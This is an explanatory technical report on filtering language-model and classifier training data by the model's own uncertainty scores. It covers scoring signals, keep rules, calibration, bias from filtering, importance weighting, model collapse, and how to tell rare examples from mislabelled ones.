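# What Is Lost When Training Data Is Filtered by a Model's Own Uncertainty

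## What does it mean to filter training data by a model's own uncertainty?

Uncertainty-based data filtering is a way of choosing what a machine-learning model trains on. A model processes each candidate example, a formula turns the result into a score for how unsure the model is, and developers use that score to decide whether to keep the example. Many developers use it for language models, which learn to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Several of the scores come from earlier research on image classifiers.

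Some filtering is hard to avoid, because much training text comes from automated copies of the web. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of about 250 billion web pages, with crawlers collecting another three to five billion each month. No team can read that much, so a score that needs no human reader is attractive. But a model can be uncertain about text for different reasons. A page may be garbled or false, or it may record a fact, a dialect or a line of argument that is rare in the model's training data. A filter based on the score alone treats both kinds of page alike.

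### The procedure

The procedure has three steps. A scoring model processes each example. A formula then computes an uncertainty score from the model's outputs or internal states. A keep rule uses the scores to decide which examples to keep, such as the half with the lowest scores. Albalak and colleagues describe data selection in general as a utility function that gives each data point a number and a selection mechanism that acts on it.

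The model that scores the text may be separate from the model that trains on the filtered result. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, scored web text with reference models of 124 million to 52 billion parameters, then trained new models from scratch on the text that remained after filtering. Other developers score with an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) or with the model they are training. "A model's own uncertainty" is therefore a slightly loose phrase, but the score always describes a text in relation to one particular model. A chemistry abstract may be much more predictable to a model trained on journals than to one trained on forum posts.

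### The signals

Perplexity is a standard signal for text. A language model gives each token a probability in light of the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, over the N tokens of the text:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it faced eight equally likely tokens at each step. If a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the negative natural logarithms average 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.8. If the last token is instead a rare name with probability 0.001, the average rises to 2.42 and the perplexity to about 11. The name roughly quadruples the perplexity, so a filter with a cut-off of 10 would remove the text, even though it may be good.

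The effect shrinks as the text gets longer. In a 100-token passage that is otherwise just as predictable, the same name raises the perplexity only from 2.8 to 3.0. In sequences of 2,048 tokens, the length Marion and colleagues used, it makes almost no difference. Short texts and texts dense with unfamiliar names, terms or figures are the most affected.

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible outcomes c:

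H(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) · log p(c | x)

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one outcome and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The formula does not use the correct answer. In free text, entropy can overstate uncertainty because it treats different wordings of the same answer as different outcomes. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead, the entropy is still 0.94, although the model is now fairly sure the answer is Paris. The paper's remedy, semantic entropy, adds up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning before applying the formula, which lowers the value to 0.33.

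The error L2-norm, or EL2N, comes from image classification. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define it as the expected length of the vector that separates the model's prediction from the label:

EL2N(x, y) = E ‖p(x) − y‖₂

Here p(x) lists the predicted probabilities of all classes, and y has a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other. Suppose a model predicts probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes. If the label is the first class, the error vector is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the score is 0.37. If the label is the third class, the score is 1.16. The entropy is 0.80 in both cases. EL2N reflects both the model's uncertainty and its error, so a mislabelled picture has low entropy and a high EL2N when the network confidently predicts a class other than the label. Paul and colleagues took the score a few epochs into training (an epoch is one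 pass through the data) and averaged it over ten runs, since a single network gave a less useful ranking. For text, Marion and colleagues averaged the norm over the tokens of a sequence.

A different approach is to follow an example through training. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count a forgetting event each time a network classifies an example correctly at one check and wrongly at the next:

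F(i) = number of steps t at which acc(i, t) = 1 and acc(i, t+1) = 0

An example with the history right, wrong, right, right, wrong has two forgetting events. To save computation, the team checked an example only when it came up for training. In the ranking, they treated examples the network never learned as if it had forgotten them infinitely often. The share of examples with no forgetting events depends heavily on the dataset. Across five runs, the network never forgot 92 percent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, but only 31 percent of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) describes a related score, dynamic uncertainty, which averages the variance of the correct label's probability over a moving window of epochs.

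Agreement among repeated samples suits questions with short answers. A developer draws m answers from the model at random and takes the share that the most common answer receives:

A(x) = (1/m) · max_a (number of samples equal to a)

If seven of ten samples give the answer 12, agreement is 0.7. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed low agreement as a sign of low confidence. If a reference answer exists, developers can instead check the samples against it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a model each question with ten different prompts and, for each prompt, collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. The fraction of correct answers, which they call P_Correct, estimates whether the model knows the fact. A model that gives the same wrong answer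 every time has an agreement of 1 but a P_Correct of 0.

The last signal does not depend on the model's output at all. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a hidden state h, one of the vectors of numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. It usually has the form

P(true) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), the researchers encoded one factual claim at a time and applied the probe to the last token at a middle layer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses an average over all the tokens of a response, in vectors of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers. A probe needs labelled examples before it can score anything. For the factuality experiments the labels came from a separate program that checked claims against reference documents, so some outside judgement entered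 a signal that otherwise reflects the model's internal knowledge.

These scores are related, but they don't all measure the same quantity. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that the field has no generally accepted definition of data difficulty. No score by itself separates uncertainty that more data would remove from uncertainty due to noise or real ambiguity.

### Keep rules

Marion and colleagues compared keeping the bottom, middle or top of the score distribution. To keep the middle 30 percent, for instance, they removed everything below the 35th percentile and above the 65th. *InstructDiff* (2026) applies the same three rules to fine-tuning data, scored by perplexity or by average per-token entropy, and keeps a tenth of most datasets.

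Other developers set a fixed limit. *LegalOne* (2026), which presents a family of models for Chinese law, dropped every text with a perplexity above 30 under Qwen-3-4B-base, a general-purpose model. *BhashaKritika* (2025), which presents a collection of machine-written text in Indian languages, set its limit for each language at the 80th percentile of scores on a validation set of clean, high-quality samples. Such a limit rejects a fifth of those samples. Manual inspection showed that the limit excluded good texts in some languages, so the developers raised it there.

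Rules that keep only examples of middling uncertainty discard the easiest examples as well as the hardest. *EXaMCaP* (2026) removes examples with very high or very low perplexity from data about charts. *QUBRIC* (2026), on reinforcement learning (training by reward), keeps only tasks on which the starting model succeeds 20 to 50 percent of the time. It argues that a model learns little from tasks it nearly always passes, and that tasks it nearly always fails yield few rewards and contain more noise.

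A high perplexity score can be a reason to discard a training example or to keep it. The LegalOne developers took high perplexity as a sign of poor quality. *PPL-Factory* (2026) treats it as a sign that an example is difficult and useful for training, and *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tests a rule that prefers high-perplexity examples. The losses this report examines arise when a rule removes the examples the model is most uncertain about, whether or not it also removes the easiest ones.

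### Where developers use these filters, and why

In pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, developers filter by perplexity because training on fewer tokens takes less computation and garbled pages tend to have high perplexity. But scoring the text also takes computation. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, replaced perplexity with simple word-frequency statistics and cut the time by a factor of more than 1,000. They also object that a scoring model is unreliable on noisy or unfamiliar text, which is the material a filter has to judge. Whether perplexity filters produce better models is a separate empirical question.

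Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a task. It is shorter than pretraining and uses far fewer examples, so a wrong label does more damage. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) describes a filter for a Russian text classifier. The researchers trained the classifier for ten epochs, sorted the examples by the model's confidence, found the point where the curve of sorted confidence scores bends most sharply, and removed every example below it. They also ran a control that removed the same number of examples at random, to tell whether a change came from the choice of examples or from the smaller dataset.

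Another reason to filter fine-tuning data is to reduce hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact. Gekhman and colleagues studied the conjecture that training a model on facts it doesn't already know teaches it to hallucinate. If it is true, developers should remove unfamiliar facts, even true ones, using P_Correct or a probe to identify them.

Self-training means training a model on its own outputs, usually after some selection. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), a model writes several chains of reasoning for each question and is then fine-tuned on the chains that end in the most common answer. No human supplies an answer, so the model's confidence is used as a proxy for correctness. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reviews a reinforcement learning version that rewards agreement with the majority or low entropy.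 This version removes no data, but training still pushes the model away from outputs it was unsure of.

### Data pruning, active learning and curriculum learning

Data pruning removes part of a training set, before or during training, usually based on a score for each example. It is usually compared with random pruning, which removes the same amount of data at random. Much of the research on image classifiers removes easy examples, on the reasoning that they are redundant. Toneva and colleagues dropped images that the network never misclassified after first classifying them correctly, and Paul and colleagues kept the images with the highest EL2N scores.

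Active learning starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples and a limited budget for human annotators. The model scores the examples, and people label those expected to teach it most. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) gives entropy as a typical score. With this score, annotators label the most uncertain examples, which a filter that keeps low-entropy examples would discard.

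Curriculum learning changes the order of the examples, starting with easy ones and moving on to harder ones, so the hard examples are still used. Toneva and colleagues trace the idea to a 2009 paper by Yoshua Bengio and others. A later method counted an example as easy if the model's loss on it was small, and for a language model the average loss per token is the logarithm of perplexity.

### Filters based on human notions of quality

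Quality classifiers, which are used to filter many pretraining datasets, are easy to confuse with uncertainty filters. Albalak and colleagues describe the best-known design, from a 2020 paper by Tom Brown and others, who trained a classifier to tell a reference collection of books, Wikipedia and selected web pages from unfiltered web text, and then favoured pages that resembled the reference. People decided what counted as good text by choosing that collection. An uncertainty filter uses no reference collection, and its score depends only on how well the scoring model predicts the text.

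Filtering by uncertainty is harder to distinguish from filtering by quality when people choose the scoring model's training data for its quality. In 2020, Guillaume Wenzek and others trained a small word-sequence model on Wikipedia and scored paragraphs of web text by their perplexity under it. Perplexity is formally a measure of uncertainty, but here it largely measures how closely a paragraph resembles Wikipedia. Experiments on quality classifiers can suggest what an uncertainty filter might remove, but they don't test one directly.

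### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. It sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin Bₘ, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

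ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 0.9 and its accuracy is 0.75. On the other 40, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of their day were markedly overconfident. Later evidence is mixed. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families of image models are accurate and well calibrated. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested 29 language models on factual relations and found most of them overconfident.

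Calibration matters for the scoring model as well as for the model trained on the filtered data, whose confidence may change as a result. A percentile rule uses only the order of the scores, so overconfidence that preserves the order doesn't change which examples are kept. But if the scoring model is more overconfident about some kinds of example than others, its errors on those kinds rank among the texts with the lowest uncertainty. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, for a wide class of language models, if a model is correct and highly confident on a sufficiently long input, there is another input on which its prediction is wrong and its log-perplexity is close to zero.

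## How does removing uncertain examples change what a model learns?

Filtering changes the mix of examples in the training data, and the model fits the new mix. A short formula gives the new mix for any rule for choosing which examples to keep. Some rules remove certain inputs entirely, while others change how often each answer appears for the inputs that remain.

### The distribution after filtering

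Suppose an input x and an answer y occur together with probability p(x, y), and a rule keeps such a pair with probability w(x, y). The kept pairs then follow the distribution

q(x, y) = p(x, y) · w(x, y) / Z, with Z = Σ p(x, y) · w(x, y)

Z is the share of all data that the rule keeps. Under random pruning, w is the same for every pair, so it cancels and q equals p. The model gets less data, drawn from the same distribution. Under a rule with a cut-off, w is 1 on one side of the cut-off and 0 on the other. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) proves that as the dataset grows, the kept part converges to the original distribution restricted to the accepted region and rescaled. Collecting more data doesn't fill the gap, because the rule keeps rejecting the same region.

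Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the given answers. A flexible model with enough data minimises it by matching how often each answer occurs at each input. After filtering, those frequencies are

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · w(x, y) / Σ_y′ p(y′ | x) · w(x, y′)

### Rules that depend only on the input

If w is the same for every answer at a given input, it cancels, and q(y | x) equals p(y | x). The answers to each input keep their original proportions, and only the frequency of the inputs changes. Filtering by a classifier's entropy has this effect, as does filtering by agreement among sampled answers to a question.

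If 70 percent of annotators label an input A and 30 percent label it B, and a scoring model assigns exactly these probabilities, the entropy is 0.61. A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 removes the input and all its labels, while a cut-off of 0.65 keeps them all, so neither filter leaves a false record of what the annotators chose.

Filtering does its damage on the removed inputs, where a model's predictions can take any value without affecting the training loss, as Ayed and Hayou point out. The damage is smaller when similar inputs remain. Moser and colleagues describe a measure of this called coverage, the share of the data distribution that lies within a set distance of some kept example. Filtering can drop half of a cluster of near-duplicates and barely lower coverage, but it leaves a rare kind of input uncovered if it drops the only examples.

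Filtering that leaves the remaining answers undistorted can still change what a model learns if the model is too inflexible to fit the data. A straight line fitted to curved data balances errors across all the inputs, so removing some inputs moves the line everywhere, including where the data are intact.

In running text, the two kinds of rule overlap, because each token is the answer at one position and part of the input at later ones. The average entropy of a passage doesn't use the probability of the tokens that actually occur, but each token affects the entropy at later positions. If one continuation leads into predictable prose and another into a list of unfamiliar names, a filter on average entropy is more likely to keep the first. Filtering whole passages by entropy therefore distorts some next-token frequencies too.

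### Rules that depend on the answer

Perplexity, EL2N, forgetting events and P_Correct all depend on the given answer. If the filter in the example drops every label to which the scoring model gives a probability under 0.5, it removes all the Bs and keeps all the As, so the remaining labels are 100 percent A.

A model trained on the original labels would predict A with a confidence of 0.7 and match 70 percent of new labels. A model trained on the filtered labels would also predict A and match 70 percent, but with a confidence of 1, so the gap between confidence and accuracy would grow from 0 to 0.3. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would give both models the same score. Only measurements of real models can show whether they become this overconfident.

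The scores and the arithmetic are the same whether the Bs are errors or correct labels. A confidence of 1 is justified when the input is a photograph of a cat and the Bs are careless annotators' mistakes. But if the input is an ambiguous sentence with two legitimate readings, the filter has removed correct information. A poor scoring model makes the result worse. If it gives A a score of only 0.4, the filter removes every A, and the trained model predicts B with full confidence but is right only 30 percent of the time.

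Answer-dependent rules that keep the hardest examples distort the answers in the opposite direction. Ayed and Hayou simulated this with logistic regression, a simple two-class model, on points with noisy labels, keeping those whose labels differed most from the true model's predictions. When they kept 20 percent of the points, the most common labels in opposite corners of the space swapped. In a version with a million points, the trained model stayed worse than the best possible one no matter how much data they allowed. They also prove that strong pruning by label-dependent scores has this limit in general.

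### Repeated filtering

A softer rule keeps each example with the probability that the scoring model gives its label. In the first round, it keeps 70 percent of the As and 30 percent of the Bs. The remaining As make up 49 percent of the original data and the remaining Bs make up 9 percent, so A's share rises from 70 percent to 49/58, or about 84.5 percent.

If a developer repeats the process with the newly trained model as the scoring model, the result depends on where the next batch of labels comes from.

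| Round | Share of A, filtering fresh human labels | Share of A, filtering the model's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| 2 | 0.927 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 0.967 | 0.999 |

With fresh human labels, the data return to 70/30 each round, but the scoring model has become more one-sided, and the ratio of A to B after k rounds is (7/3)^(k+1). With the model's own outputs, both the data and the scores have shifted, so each round squares the ratio, which reaches (7/3)^(2^k) after k rounds. Fresh human labels therefore slow the drift but don't stop it unless the developer also keeps the original scoring model, in which case A's share is 0.845 in every round.

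The share of a rarer answer shrinks faster. If there are only two answers, one that makes up 5 percent of the labels falls to 0.3 percent after one round. These figures are calculated by assuming that each model reproduces its training frequencies exactly. Real models only approximate them.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting compensates for unequal selection by multiplying each kept example's loss by 1/w, where w is the probability of keeping that example. Out of 100 labels, the soft rule keeps an average of 49 As and 9 Bs. Weighting each A by 1/0.7 and each B by 1/0.3 brings the average totals back to 70 and 30. This adds random variation, because about nine Bs now represent thirty.

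The cut-off rule leaves no Bs to weight. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, give the size of the resulting error. If a selection method can never choose the points in a set I, the weighted estimate of the average loss over a pool of N points falls short by the expected value of

(1/N) · Σ_{n ∈ I} Lₙ

where Lₙ is the loss on point n. This is the excluded points' contribution to the average. Errors on those points have no influence on training, whatever the weights on the rest.

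Farquhar and colleagues studied active learning, where the method picks points one at a time without replacement and the selection probabilities change after each pick. Plain 1/w weights don't remove the bias in that setting. For the m-th of M points picked, the team derived the weight

vₘ = 1 + ((N − M) / (N − m)) · (1 / ((N − m + 1) · qₘ) − 1)

where qₘ is the probability of picking that point at that step. If the method picks uniformly at random, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. The weights remove the bias only if every remaining point has some chance of selection. A developer can ensure this by making a small share of the picks at random.

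Ayed and Hayou apply the same idea to data pruning. In their simulation, 90 percent of the data they kept were the points with the best scores, and 10 percent were a random sample of the rejected points. With enough data, the corrected models approached the best possible one at every level of pruning, but the method doesn't always beat random pruning. The weights can also be large. If 20 percent of the dataset is kept, the random sample is 2 percent of the dataset and represents the rejected 82 percent, so each of its points has a weight of 41.

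### When biased selection helps

Removing the bias doesn't always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues first fitted a straight line to actively chosen points from a curve. The chosen points over-represented unusual parts of the data, and weighting them brought the line close to the one the whole pool would give. The team then trained a neural network of about 80,000 parameters on images of handwritten digits, with unbalanced classes and some wrong labels. The weights again removed the bias in the estimated loss, this time without adding variance, but the network trained with them did slightly worse on test data than one trained without them.

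The explanation involves overfitting, which makes a flexible network's training loss lower than its loss on new data. Active learning has the opposite effect because it picks hard examples, which raise the training loss. In the digit experiment, the two errors were of similar size and partly cancelled, so correcting for the choice of examples left the error from overfitting. A straight line can hardly overfit, so the same correction clearly helped there.

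This benefit should not extend to filters that keep only the examples the model is confident about. Easy examples make the training loss too low, as overfitting does, so the two errors would add up. This is inferred from the argument and not from a test, because Farquhar and colleagues tested only selection that favours hard or unusual points.

A second reason for leaving a selection uncorrected concerns how informative each example is. *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon, 2023) studies a one-step version of active learning in which a surrogate model serves as the scoring model. Its selection rule picks examples before anyone labels them, so it is input-dependent.

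Suppose we want to estimate the slope θ of a line through the origin, y = θx + noise, from n measurements with noise variance τ². The expected squared error of the slope is τ² / Σ xᵢ². Points with x far from zero reduce this error the most, so it makes sense to choose them. Importance weighting would then give those points smaller weights, because the selection rule chose them more often, and would discard part of their advantage. More generally, the selection increases the curvature of the loss, which is how steeply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. Higher curvature makes the parameter estimates more precise, but unbiased weighting returns the curvature to its original level.

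The gain from unweighted selection over unbiased selection can be arbitrarily large. If x is spread evenly over an interval around zero and the rule keeps half the points, the best unweighted selection has an error 24 percent lower than the best unbiased one. If a few points lie very far out and the rule keeps only a tiny fraction of the points, the error of unbiased selection is more than 30 times as large.

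All of this holds only if the parameters that are best for the selected data are also best for the full data. Otherwise, adding more data eventually stops reducing the error. A correct linear model meets this condition when the rule selects examples by their inputs alone. The 70/30 example with a cut-off on the label's probability doesn't, because the best predicted probability for A rises from 0.7 to 1.

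Kolossov and colleagues also selected from 34,345 examples in a two-class image task. Good selection kept the test error near the full-data level with as little as 40 percent of the examples, and sometimes brought it below that level. In most of their settings, the best rules favoured examples about which the surrogate was uncertain. But when the model had many parameters relative to the amount of data, easier examples were sometimes better, and taking only the very hardest could fail badly. The theory therefore supports biased selection, but more often in favour of uncertain examples than against them.

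### Model collapse

Models can also lose the tail, the many kinds of example that each occur rarely, without any filter. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies model collapse, the decline that occurs in a chain of models when each one trains on the output of the one before. The models first lose information about the tail, then converge on a distribution that barely resembles the original and often has much less variety.

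Finite sampling is enough to make a model lose rare items. If a model generates 1,000 samples, an item with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37 percent chance of not appearing. If it doesn't appear and the next model trains only on those samples, the item is permanently lost. Limited models and imperfect training add further errors.

In the 70/30 example, resampling is slower than filtering and does not always favor the majority label. If each model draws labels at random from its own distribution and the next model trains on them, the expected share of A stays at 0.70, but the actual share drifts until one label dies out. A survives with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Under the soft filter, the majority label gains in every round. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that the expected time to total collapse grows in proportion to the number of samples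 times the entropy of the starting distribution. With 1,000 labels per generation, that is on the order of a thousand generations in this example, whereas the soft filter takes A to 0.999 in three.

Experiments on collapse often mix the two processes. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on text that its predecessor had generated. Perplexity on real text worsened, though only slightly when they kept a tenth of the original data in each generation. They generated the text by beam search, which in effect filters by confidence because it looks for highly probable sequences instead of drawing at random. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that such methods over-represent common text even when the model matches the real distribution perfectly.

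Sampling at a low temperature has a similar effect. A temperature of 0.3 raises each probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescales the results, which turns a 70/30 split into about 94/6. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive language models on generated children's stories and found that test error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

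Their main result, a response to the more alarming predictions, was that test error stayed level or fell when the generated stories accumulated alongside the originals. Error rose when each new dataset replaced the old one. For linear models, they prove that accumulation keeps the error below a fixed limit over any number of generations. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) likewise concludes that synthetic data don't make collapse inevitable. In its analysis, a model collapses if unstable models feed into its training data, directly or through other models.

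A model can lose the tail of its data, meaning the rare cases, even when its average error is stable. In an experiment on face images, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulating data preserved major variation such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argue that the catastrophic versions depend on unrealistic assumptions, chiefly that developers throw away all earlier data. They still expect some real loss of the tail, but say its extent and speed are unclear.

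Filtering can undo the protection that comes from accumulating data across generations. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, analyse a chain in which each generation fits a normal distribution to all the data so far. Without a filter, the expected variance settles near its original value, at about 99 percent with 200 samples per generation. If each generation instead adds only the samples closest to a fixed target, the variance shrinks towards zero, even though the original data stay in the pool. The target represents a narrow reference dataset or a preference, so the proof doesn't directly cover uncertainty filters. However, keeping only the most probable samples is closely similar, because under a normal distribution those are the samples nearest the mean. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026)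 summarises a related 2024 result by Ferbach and others, who found that repeatedly curating a model's outputs by a fixed preference amounts to optimising that preference. They also found that this risks amplifying bias and that real data have a stabilising effect.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) makes the most direct comparison, filtering synthetic text by its likelihood over successive generations. For a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, keeping the text its generator scored as most likely had the same effect as discarding text at random. For transformers, the networks behind current language models, this filter was clearly worse than random discarding and sped up the loss of rare words. The paper attributes the difference to transformers ranking whole lines more sharply. Filtering by a separate reference model's likelihood removed nearly every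 rare word within twelve generations and worsened perplexity on human text more than no filtering did.

Reversing the rule only partly helps. In the same experiments, a filter that favoured rare content helped somewhat. Surplexity filtering, which keeps the generated documents that the model predicts least well, delays collapse as measured by the model's own entropy and perplexity. But *No Model Required* (2026) found that this method failed to preserve diversity on measures that don't rely on the model.

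## Are confusing examples rare, hard or wrong, and does it help to train on them?

An image classifier can give the same low score to a photograph of an unusual horse and a photograph of a horse mislabelled "donkey". *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a similar pair. More pictures of unusual horses would teach the classifier to recognise the first one, but no extra pictures would correct the second one's label. A filter that drops low-scoring examples removes both. Whether that helps depends on how many of the confusing examples are wrong and whether the model can learn from the others.

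### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as a model sees more data of the same kind. Irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty comes from noise or real ambiguity and remains however much data a developer adds. After ten tosses of a fair coin, an estimate of how often it lands heads has a standard error of about 0.16. A million tosses reduce the error to 0.0005 but don't make the next toss any easier to predict.

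The entropy of a single model's prediction mixes the two. A common way to separate them is to train K models on the same task and compare their predictions p₁, …, p_K with the average prediction p̄:

H(p̄) = (1/K) · Σₖ H(pₖ) + D

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and D measures how much the models disagree. Researchers interpret the first term as irreducible uncertainty and D as reducible, since models with enough data should come to agree. If two models each give "horse" and "donkey" a probability of 0.5, the total is 0.69 and D is zero. If one model is certain of "horse" and the other of "donkey", the total is again 0.69, but D accounts for all of it.

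Reducible and irreducible uncertainty are much harder to separate on real data. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) estimated both for ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the estimates were so closely correlated that they measured nearly the same thing. A position paper, *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), notes that in practice one estimate detects unfamiliar kinds of input about as well as the other, and the same is true for predicting disagreement among human annotators.

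*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) objects that correlation between the two uncertainty estimates doesn't by itself prove they have failed. If the unusual pictures in a collection are also the ambiguous ones, even perfect estimates would be correlated. The objection is hard to settle on natural data because nobody can observe the true values.

### Planting errors and rare examples

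D'souza and colleagues avoided this problem by building datasets in which they knew why each image was difficult. They started from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They shuffled the labels of 20 percent of the training images and used another 20 percent as atypical examples. In one version, the atypical images appeared once and the typical ones twice. In another, the atypical images were those least consistent with the rest of the collection, according to a published score. They then tracked the probability a network gave to each image's label over 60 epochs.

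The test uses data augmentation, which creates altered copies of an image, here by random flips and crops. If extra data reduces uncertainty about rare images but not about mislabelled ones, the copies should raise the rare images' scores faster. Without augmentation, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily, and the overlap grew during training until the ranking could no longer separate them. With every image augmented, the rare images moved up the ranking, while the mislabelled ones stayed near the bottom until late in training, when the network began to memorise wrong labels.

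Augmenting every image for three epochs, and then only the lowest-scoring fifth in each epoch, separated the two groups most cleanly and kept them apart until the end of training. In the version based on frequency, this also raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 60.7 to 83.1 percent. On CIFAR-100, accuracy reached 48.8 percent, compared with 36.7 percent without augmentation and 54.3 percent with every image augmented.

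The experiment shows that the response to extra data provides information that a single score does not. But randomly shuffled labels are fairly easy to detect because most are absurd. An annotator who confuses two similar dog breeds makes errors that look much more like rare examples.

*GradTail* (Chen, Casser and colleagues, 2022) instead uses each example's gradient, the direction in which the example would change the model's parameters. It computes the normalised dot product of that gradient with the average gradient. If the value is near zero, the model can learn the example without interfering with the rest, and *GradTail* calls the example "rare". If the value is clearly negative, learning the example would undo what the model learns elsewhere, and *GradTail* calls it "hard". In a two-dimensional test with 10,000 points of one class and 400 of another, the "rare" points lay along the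 true boundary between the classes, while the points with high entropy looked randomly scattered.

The team then moved the small class deep into the large one, so that the large class was more common at every location. The method now classified no points as "rare" and the entire small class as "hard", even though every label was correct. Examples can therefore look like irreducible noise simply because other examples with similar inputs outnumber them. A minority answer to a question is outnumbered in the same way.

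### Clues from the course of training

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) sorts training examples by how a model's predictions change from epoch to epoch. For an example x with label y, it records the probability pₑ(y | x) after each of E epochs and computes the mean and the standard deviation:

μ = (1/E) · Σₑ pₑ(y | x)

σ = √( (1/E) · Σₑ (pₑ(y | x) − μ)² )

In this method, μ is called confidence and σ is called variability. Plotting one against the other produces a map with three regions. The histories in this table are invented to show how the regions differ.

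| Region | Probability of the label in five epochs | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Hard to learn | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Models trained only on the most ambiguous third of the data did better than models trained on all of it when the test data came from an unfamiliar source. Models could not learn from much smaller sets of ambiguous examples alone, so they also needed easy examples. The hard-to-learn examples contained many errors. When people checked two datasets, they found faulty labels in 67 percent of the examples the method flagged in one and 76 percent in the other, compared with 13 and 4 percent of the examples it did not flag.

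A filter that keeps only the highest-confidence examples removes most of the labelling errors, but it also removes the ambiguous examples that helped most on unfamiliar tests.

A rule based on variability can avoid this. In *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty*, He, Yang and colleagues (2023) kept the ImageNet pictures whose predictions fluctuated most during training. They removed a quarter of the pictures, mostly easy ones but some hard ones, and accuracy fell from 79.58 to 79.54 percent. Some of the hard pictures they removed were probably mislabelled, such as a cowboy boot labelled "buckle". Hard pictures they kept were unusual but recognisable, such as black swans among white ones. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method made the right choice.

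Researchers also disagree about what a mislabelled example looks like during training. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares two pictures of harmless moles, one wrongly labelled as melanoma and the other correctly labelled but hard to learn. Entropy alone could not reliably tell such cases apart. The paper found that predictions for mislabelled images mostly contradicted the label throughout training, while predictions for hard but correct images sometimes matched it and sometimes didn't.

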